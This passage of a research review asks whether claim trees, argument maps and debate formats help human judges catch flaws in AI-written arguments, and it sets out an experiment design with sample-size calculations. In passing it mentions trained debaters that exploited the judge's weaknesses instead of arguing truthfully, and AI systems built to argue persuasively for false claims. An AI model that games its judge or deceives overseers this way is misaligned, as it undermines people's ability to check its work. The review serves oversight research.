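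One of the problems asks for the area in square feet of a bathroom that is 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 tiles long. In the graph format, a box for the width in inches leads to one for the width in feet, and the two side lengths lead to the area. The graph is simpler than a claim tree because its boxes mostly hold quantities and its lines stand for calculations, but it shows dependencies in the same way.

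| Format | Correct verdicts | Faulty step found | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Interactive pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

The verdict scores are hard to interpret because nine of the ten explanations were wrong. A student who answered "wrong" every time would have scored 90%, more than any of the four groups. A format could therefore raise the score just by making students more suspicious. Each student saw only one correct explanation, so each format had about 31 judgments of correct explanations, too few to tell whether the graph also led students to reject them. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance and say that a balanced set of 18 questions would have tired the students.

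#### Did students really find more errors?

Suspicion alone can't explain the scores for finding the faulty step. The explanations had four to seven steps, so a student who rejected every explanation and guessed the step would be right only 14% to 25% of the time.

Students with plain text missed at most about 30% of the faulty explanations. By a rough calculation from the published figures, if they had rejected those too and guessed a step in each, the share of faulty steps they found would have risen by at most 7 or 8 percentage points. The graph group led by 19 points, so its students must have found more errors than extra guessing would explain.

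It is much less certain that the graph was responsible. All three interactive formats also had features that plain text lacked: a two-panel layout with the problem beside the explanation, a summary of the key quantities, colours that marked the same variable throughout, and buttons for moving through the steps. Interactive text had these features without a graph, and it accounts for 13 of the 19 points. Zhou and colleagues report no test of the remaining 6-point gap between interactive text and the graph. The three interactive formats did not differ significantly on verdicts.

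So the study supports the reading aids as a package, but any one of them could have produced most of the benefit. For example, marking a number in the same colour in the problem and the explanation makes it easy to spot when the AI copied it wrongly, with or without a graph. A trial report could also use colour to link a number in the tree to the page it came from.

The statistics also contain an apparent mistake. The paper reports the same overall test result, H(3) = 13.12 and p = 0.004, for verdicts, for finding the faulty step and for time. Three different measures would almost never give identical values, so at least two of the three results are probably copying errors. The result for time is especially doubtful, since no two formats differed significantly in time. The separate comparisons between the graph and plain text look more reliable, with different values for verdicts (p = 0.003)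 and for finding the faulty step (p < 0.001).

Zhou and colleagues planted nine kinds of error, including arithmetic slips, wrong unit conversions and missing steps. They suggest that the interactive formats help with all nine, because students using those formats tended to score higher on most of them. But the difference was not significant for any single kind, and each student saw only one example of each. Like the puzzle experiment, this one does not show whether a graph helps people notice what is missing.

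#### Why the ratings differ between the two experiments

Students gave the graph the highest ratings for overall satisfaction and for help in understanding the solution and spotting mistakes. Wang and colleagues' participants liked their map least on the verbal puzzles, where it helped most. The ratings may differ because the students' graphs were smaller and their problems easier. Students saw at most seven steps of school mathematics and could reveal them one at a time. The verbal puzzles led to branching maps, and about one person in six complained about the branches.

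These two experiments suggest that small graphs revealed gradually are easier to accept than large branching ones. Participants in Wang and colleagues' study also rated the ability to open and close branches highest among the map's features. But many AI claims may need trees too large to show all at once, and if some branches are hidden, a reader may never open the one with the flaw.

The mathematics was also easy for the participants, who had all taken at least one mathematics course beyond high school. Each step was a calculation they could redo. Zhou and colleagues compare the participants to code reviewers, who check work written by someone else. The comparison is fair only for AI claims that the reviewer understands.

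### Reading a map and building one

Education research on argument maps goes back further, and it covers both students who read finished maps and students who build their own. In AI supervision, a judge usually receives a finished tree, so the evidence about building maps applies mainly to systems such as GroundWork, in which people assemble the argument themselves.

#### Reading a finished map

Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart (2010), in *The evaluation of argument mapping as a learning tool*, gave 400 students ten minutes to study either a map or a text of an argument about whether computers can think. Those who studied a map did better on a memory test but not on a comprehension test.

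Dwyer and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2013 with 131 students and a 30-statement version of the argument. In a lecture hall, map readers scored 8.0 out of 28 on recall, and text readers scored 5.8. Students who worked alone did somewhat worse, but map readers had a similar advantage. The comprehension test asked whether each of 12 statements supported or opposed the claim that computers can think. Students averaged between 6.5 and 7.4, barely above the 6 they would get by guessing. Map readers did no better than text readers on this test.

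Another experiment, with 286 students and an argument about the causes of aggression, tested whether the gain in memory lasts. When the argument had 30 statements, map readers scored 10.8 out of 24 immediately afterwards and text readers scored 7.8. When it had 50 statements, both groups remembered less and their scores were closer, at 6.5 for map readers and 5.3 for text readers. A week later, the 199 students who came back showed no reliable difference between map and text.

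These results give little reason to expect better verdicts from maps. The researchers took the map away before the tests, whereas a judge can normally look at the tree while deciding. The comprehension test was also so hard that it could easily have missed a real benefit. Still, maps didn't help people recognise which side a statement was on, which is easier than judging whether the statement is true or the step is sound.

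#### Building a map

Students who build a map have to work out for themselves which statements support which. In the last of the 2013 experiments, Dwyer and colleagues compared building a map, writing an outline and writing a summary. *The Evaluation of Argument Mapping as a Learning Tool*, a thesis on these experiments, reports that students who built maps and students who wrote outlines both had better immediate recall than students who wrote summaries. An outline has the same hierarchy as a map but no boxes or arrows, so part of the benefit probably comes from organising the argument rather than drawing it.

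The strongest results for map building come from a 12-week seminar for first-year students at Princeton University, described in *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018). Students turned passages from academic philosophy into maps. They worked in small groups, spent about five and a half hours a week on exercises and received individual feedback. The researchers tested them before and after the seminar with logical-reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law-school entrance test.

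The 105 seminar students answered 2.6 more questions correctly at the end than at the start, while 56 students who hadn't taken the seminar improved by 0.5. The seminar students had started slightly lower, and their advantage was about 1.5 questions after adjusting for this. A grader who didn't know which students had taken the seminar also gave the seminar students' essays higher marks for structure, accuracy and understanding, though the comparison included only 15 of their essays.

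This is a substantial improvement in reasoning, but the maps may not have caused it. The researchers couldn't assign students to the seminar at random. The other students also weren't trained to analyse arguments without diagrams, so the seminar's close reading, discussion and feedback could explain much of the gain. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge this, and had begun laboratory experiments comparing diagrams with matching prose.

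One part of the training could help people judge AI claims. The students' maps used dashed boxes for premises that an argument needs but doesn't state. Someone who has spent weeks filling in such boxes might look at the step from C1 and C2 to C and ask what else has to be true. Finished maps can include these boxes too, but only if whoever draws them thinks of the missing premises. It would be worth testing whether a short course in building maps helps people catch errors in AI-written arguments, since they would not have to rely on the AI to include every premise.

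### Diagrams of safety arguments

Engineers in fields such as medical devices and cars write assurance cases, which argue from evidence that a system will work as intended. Safety cases, like the one Buhl and colleagues sketched, are one kind. Many assurance cases use Goal Structuring Notation, which diagrams claims, the strategies for supporting them, and the evidence. These diagrams are claim trees, and reviewers have to decide whether to accept their conclusions.

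Most of the evidence on the notation is opinion. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) reports the experience of 19 practitioners. Seventeen had used structured notations such as this one, and 13 had used written narratives. Many thought the notations helped them and their colleagues organise information, but four were critical. One of the four complained that the notation's details distract from the premises and reasoning.

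Reviewers may have the same trouble. According to *LLMs as Judges* (2025), which draws on earlier engineering literature, reviewers often have to search a large document for the argument and its evidence. This can lead them to review the presentation of the case and neglect the argument. Reviewers also usually know much less about the system than its developers, who may write as if everyone shared their knowledge. People who review AI claims are in a similar position.

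#### Written alternatives

In the NASA report *Assurance Arguments for the Non-graphically-inclined*, Heavner and Holloway (2017) proposed two written formats for people who find diagrams hard to read. One is a table. The other resembles a short paper. It states the main conclusion, lists the supporting conclusions as an indented outline, then argues for each from the bottom up, so that readers see the evidence for a claim before the text relies on it.

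The report suggests that the paper format suits reviewers who know little about the system, because it spells everything out, and that the table may suit experts, who can fill in gaps. It bases both suggestions on studies of how people learn from texts, and doesn't test the formats or claim that one is better.

Heavner and Holloway also warn that repeating an assumption may make readers more confident in an argument than it deserves, so they recommend stating each assumption once, at the highest level where it applies. A claim tree that repeats a fact under several branches could mislead a judge in the same way, by making one piece of evidence look like several.

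#### What experiments have measured

None of this work measured whether reviewers judge a safety argument more accurately as a diagram or as text. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) describes an experiment on notation, but the experiment tested whether notation changes how people structure a safety argument, not whether reviewers catch flaws in one.

The closest experiments come from computer security and compare tables with diagrams for describing risks. *Model comprehension for security risk assessment* reports that people extracted information more accurately from tables than from diagrams on simple tasks and some complex ones. A reviewer asked whether the diagrams had been at an unfair disadvantage, so Labunets, Massacci and Tedeschi ran a follow-up with 61 professionals and included a plainer diagram with text labels instead of icons.

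Tables may only be better for lookup tasks, where a person finds a stated fact, such as which threat a safeguard addresses. Judging an argument also requires working out whether the stated facts are enough to support the conclusion. Still, these results are a reason to include a table or an indented outline in any test of a claim tree, because either can show the levels of an argument without boxes and arrows.

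## How to test whether the tree made the difference

No published experiment with human judges appears to have compared a claim tree or a recursive debate with free-form debate. Ought did not test free-form debate, the OpenAI team reported no accuracy figures, and the experiments on layout did not include an opposing debater.

The nearest comparison, in Guan and Hou's *When Debate Fails* (2026), used only machines. They trained a small open model to play both roles in prover-estimator debate about long texts, and compared this with a recursive debate that had the same limits on depth and branching. Larger language models judged the claim at the bottom. Guan and Hou report that the trained debaters exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative routines instead of arguing truthfully. A stronger model might do better, since this one had only about a billion parameters.

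### Five conditions

An experiment with people could show the same root claims to similar judges in five ways.

| Condition | What the judge gets besides the claim and its sources | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|
| No argument | Nothing | (baseline) |
| Plain text | One argument for the claim, under headings | Against no argument: the value of the argument |
| Tree | The same sentences as a claim tree | Against plain text: the layout |
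| Free-form debate | The claim's defender and an opponent, in ordinary turns | Against plain text: the opponent |
| Recursive debate | The same two debaters, following one branch down | Against free-form debate: narrowing the dispute |

Judges in every condition should be able to open the sources, but not have time to read them all. The first condition matters because an argument can make people's judgments worse. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI-generated answers against documents. AI-written explanations and a tool that retrieved relevant passages both saved time compared with the document alone, but people with the explanations relied more on the AI's answers and were worse at detecting wrong ones.

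The tree and the plain text need to contain identical sentences. The two debates can't be limited to those sentences, because objections add new content, but both should have the same debaters, sources and total length. Judges need the same time limit in every format. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues let the judge end the debate and penalised long debates, since debaters with unlimited time could have revealed the whole hidden story. Each verdict should come from one judge, so that no format benefits from combining several judges' votes.

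Experimenters can prepare the debates in advance, because Khan and colleagues found that people were equally accurate whether they read a finished debate or took part in it. Judges may favour whoever speaks last, so Carro and colleagues had both debaters write each round at the same time and made a second version with the order swapped.

The simpler conditions need as much care as the tree. In one of Elasky and colleagues' programming tests, debate beat consultancy by 14 points of macro-F1. The lead fell to 7 points with simpler instructions, 3 with a stronger judge, and 2 with both, and that last difference could be chance. The lead shrank because consultancy improved, while debate did no worse.

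A sixth group could receive a placebo, a tree with its subclaims attached to the wrong branches. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews. Highlighting the words behind an AI's prediction raised their accuracy by 10 points, but highlighting random words raised it by 7. If a scrambled tree helped almost as much as a real one, little of the benefit would come from the structure.

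### Claims with known flaws

Half the claims should be true, unlike in the school mathematics study, where nine out of ten explanations were wrong. The experimenters must know the right answers and where the flaws are, and the claims must be too hard for the judges to settle without help.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) contains five sets of questions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, with worked solutions and expert notes on the errors. The most suitable set, GPQA Diamond Plus, has 191 difficult science questions, each with a correct solution and a flawed one. Experts, most of them with doctorates, reviewed the flawed solutions and rewrote many, aiming to fool a non-expert who had time to search the web and to leave one clear first error. Each question therefore provides one true root claim and one false one, 382 in all. A judge should see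 only one claim from each pair.

The notes also let graders check whether judges reject a false claim for the right reason. In one of the programming sets, people with programming expertise correctly judged whether an argument about a program was right in 92% of cases, but their account of the flaw matched the reference account in only 60%. Some mismatches are unavoidable, because an argument can contain several errors. Even a language model that had both the correct and the flawed science solutions agreed with the experts about the first error only 74% of the time. Graders therefore need a rule for judges who name a different but real error.

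In recursive debate, the experimenters could use the notes to distinguish two kinds of failure. The opponent may lead the judge to a sound branch, or it may reach the flaw without the judge recognising it. To measure the first kind, the experimenters must let the opponent look for the flaw without help.

Before FindTheFlaws could be used, someone who doesn't know which solutions are flawed would have to turn the numbered steps into trees. Recchia and colleagues also acknowledge that the dataset's errors may differ from those of an AI system trained to deceive. The experimenters could pay writers a bonus for every judge who accepts their claim, whether it is true or false. They could also ask specifically for arguments with a missing premise, which misled most of Ought's judges, and for arguments with a term that changes meaning between branches, like "the iceberg" in OpenAI's physics debates.

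True claims with bad arguments are best left out of the test, because it is unclear which verdict on them is correct. They are also hard to assess. When an argument about a program reached the right conclusion for the wrong reasons, programmers' account of the flaw matched the reference in only 26% of cases.

### What to check in a pilot

Such an experiment can easily fail, as researchers at New York University found in 2024. They asked people who couldn't program to decide which of two outputs a piece of code would produce. In debates, two language models argued for different outputs, while in consultancy sessions, one model argued for an output that was right half the time. The researchers dropped the project after two pilots, each with five judges, ten debates and ten consultancy sessions.

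On easy questions, the models could not argue competently for wrong answers. On harder ones, both sides made too many mistakes. One model refused to help whenever its instructions suggested deception. In early trials, honest and dishonest debaters had different instructions, and their style revealed which were dishonest. Judges could search the web, but on average they visited less than one site per question.

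*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a research plan from Google DeepMind, describes the findings as mostly negative, but the researchers themselves did not count them against debate. Judges had done well even with a lone adviser, so there was little deception for debate to protect them from. A related problem is that models trained to be truthful might drift towards agreement, so Carro and colleagues later told each debater to keep to one general position.

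A pilot should test whether the false arguments fool people when presented as plain text. If people already reject nearly all of them, the main experiment can't show that a tree helps people reject false arguments.

#### How much a tree could help

The pilot should also measure how much room there is for improvement. Guo and colleagues set out three quantities for this, which in terms of accuracy are:

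- Value available = R(all information) − R(no information)
- Value people are missing = R(all information) − R(people's verdicts)
- Actual effect = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

R is the accuracy an ideal reasoner would reach using only the information in brackets. If the reasoner knows only that half the claims are true, R is 50%. If the sources settle every claim, R(all information) is 100%. The health official, who is right 72.5% of the time without a tree, could then gain up to 27.5 percentage points. A tree that raised her accuracy to 78% would give her a fifth of that gain.

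Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation cannot improve an ideal reasoner's decisions if it is derived from information the reasoner already has. So a tree built from the trial report can help only if people don't already make full use of the report. In another experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, people judged whether product reviews were positive. Explanations changed their accuracy by between −2 and +1 points, and most contained almost no useful information missing from people's own verdicts. The experimenters could have predicted this from a pilot without explanations.

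The judges' skill may also matter. According to the DeepMind plan, Irving and Askell suggested in 2019 that debate helps only judges above some minimum level of ability. Testing both laypeople and science graduates would give some idea of where that level lies.

### How many judgments it takes

Suppose judges are right 60% of the time with plain text and 70% with a tree. Experimenters usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the power) and at most a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. The number of independent judgments needed in each condition is roughly

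n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. The value 1.96 comes from the 5% limit, and 0.84 comes from the 80% power. The result is 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.21) / 0.01, or 353. A slightly more exact formula gives 356.

| Aim | Judgments per condition |
|---|---|
| Tell 60% accuracy from 70% | 356 |
| The same, with a stricter limit to allow for four comparisons | 506 |
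| Tell 35% over-trust from 25% | 658 |
| Tell 60% accuracy from 65% | 1,471 |

Measuring over-trust takes more judgments because only the false claims count towards it. The second row is a sensible minimum for this design. It requires 2,530 judgments across the five conditions, or about 630 hours if each takes 15 minutes.

#### Repeated judges and repeated claims

These figures assume that every judgment is independent. Ten verdicts from one person carry less information than ten from different people, because some people are better judges than others. The total has to grow by a factor of

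1 + (m − 1)r

where m is the number of judgments per person and r is the correlation between one person's judgments. If m is 10 and r is 0.05, the factor is 1.45, and 356 judgments become 517. That is still convenient, because 52 people per condition can supply them.

Recchia and colleagues used simulations to plan their study of confirmation bias. They estimated that 106 people answering 48 questions each would give a 90% chance of detecting an improvement of about 8 points. That is more than 2,500 judgments per group. If the judgments had been independent, about 750 per group would have been enough to tell 60% from 68%.

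Reusing claims can cause a bigger problem because some claims are much harder than others. If each condition had its own claims, with ten judgments per claim and a correlation of 0.2, the factor would be 2.8 and the total would rise to 997. Adding more judges for the same claims would soon stop helping. With 49 claims per condition, even an unlimited number of judges would provide no more information than 245 independent judgments.

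Using the same claims in every condition avoids much of this, because a hard claim then counts equally against every format. A tree may still suit some claims better than others. With the 382 claims from GPQA Diamond Plus, each claim would need only one or two judgments per condition.

#### What 49 trees can detect

Ought collected 2,722 judgments but combined them into one verdict per tree at each depth. Even if Ought had fixed its cut-offs in advance, 69% accuracy on 49 trees would have had a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

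If two formats each had their own 49 trees, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 60% to 85%, but it would miss a rise from 60% to 70% about four times in five. Trying both formats on the same trees helps a little. If the formats led to different verdicts on 30% of the trees, an experiment with 49 trees would detect a 10-point gain about one time in four, and 80% power would require about 234 trees. An experiment of Ought's size can therefore detect very large effects and show how judges go wrong, but it is too small to determine whether trees bring a moderate improvement.

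### Measuring whether honesty pays

A judge can be highly accurate just by trusting the AI blindly. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) describes a hypothetical rule called OpenTrust, in which an AI system picks an answer and the judge always believes it. On a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the right answer more than 90% of the time, so a judge following OpenTrust would have been more than 90% accurate without supervising the AI at all.

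People may do something similar. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who could talk to a language model did better than either people or the model alone. On factual questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up right and 5.6 when they ended up wrong. They did best when they sent no messages. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many people relied on their own knowledge when they knew the answer and otherwise copied the model.

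Sudhir and colleagues instead measure how much an AI system gains by arguing for the truth. They call this the agent score difference:

ASD = log p(true) − log p(false)

The first term uses the probability the judge gives to the AI's answer when the AI argues for the truth, and the second uses the probability when it argues for a falsehood. If these probabilities are 0.8 and 0.6, the score is 0.29. A score of zero means the AI is equally persuasive in both cases.

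They report their results using a version based on the Brier score. This version simplifies to 2 × [p(true) − p(false)] and runs from −2 to 2. They tested it on 100 school mathematics problems with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

| Protocol | Score |
|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| No argument | 1.24 |
| One-sided argument, no questions allowed | 1.23 |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 |

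These figures come from a single small model acting as judge, so they are weak evidence about people, but the same method can be used with human judges. If a judge gives yes-or-no verdicts, the two probabilities become the shares of true and false claims that she accepts. The official accepts 80% of true claims and 35% of false ones, so her score is 2 × (0.80 − 0.35), or 0.9. Unlike her accuracy, this score doesn't depend on what share of the AI's claims are true.

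When half the claims are true, this score and accuracy always rank the formats in the same order, so the main experiment can report either. But an average can hide a weakness that an AI system could exploit. Sudhir and colleagues recommend also looking at the worst scores, which for trees means reporting results separately for each kind of flaw. This needs planning because each result then rests on fewer judgments. Of 356 judgments, 178 concern false claims, and if those are split equally among three kinds of flaw, each kind gets about 59. That is enough to detect a fall in over-trust from 35% to 13%, but not a fall to 25%.

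### What the results would mean

The experimenters should write down how they will interpret the results before they collect any.

| Result | What it would say about trees |
|---|---|
| The tree beats the same text, with less over-trust and no loss of recall | Supports displaying arguments as trees |
| Recursive debate beats free-form debate in the same reading time | Supports using a tree to narrow a dispute |
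| Both debates beat plain text but tie with each other | The opponent helps; the tree adds little |
| The tree reduces over-trust but rejects equally many more true claims | It makes people stricter, not better at judging |
| The tree helps with false evidence and bad inferences but not missing premises | Limits trees to errors that the judge can see |
| Recursive debate wins only when the opponent reaches the flaw | Limits it to claims on which the opponent is strong |
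| A scrambled tree does as well as the real one | Counts against the structure as the cause |
| The tree or recursive debate increases over-trust | Counts against using it for supervision |

A tie between the tree and the text is harder to interpret than a win for the tree. If each condition had 356 judgments and the same accuracy of about 65%, the true difference could still plausibly be as large as 7 points in either direction. Narrowing that to 5 points takes about 700 judgments per condition. The experimenters should decide in advance what size of gain would justify the extra work of building trees, and recruit enough people to rule out a gain that large.

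Researchers should then test any winning format again, using claims that are 90% true and judges who know that the AI is usually right. This second test should measure over-trust rather than accuracy, to show whether judges still catch false claims when they are rare. Because so few claims would be false, distinguishing 35% over-trust from 25% would take about 3,290 judgments per condition.
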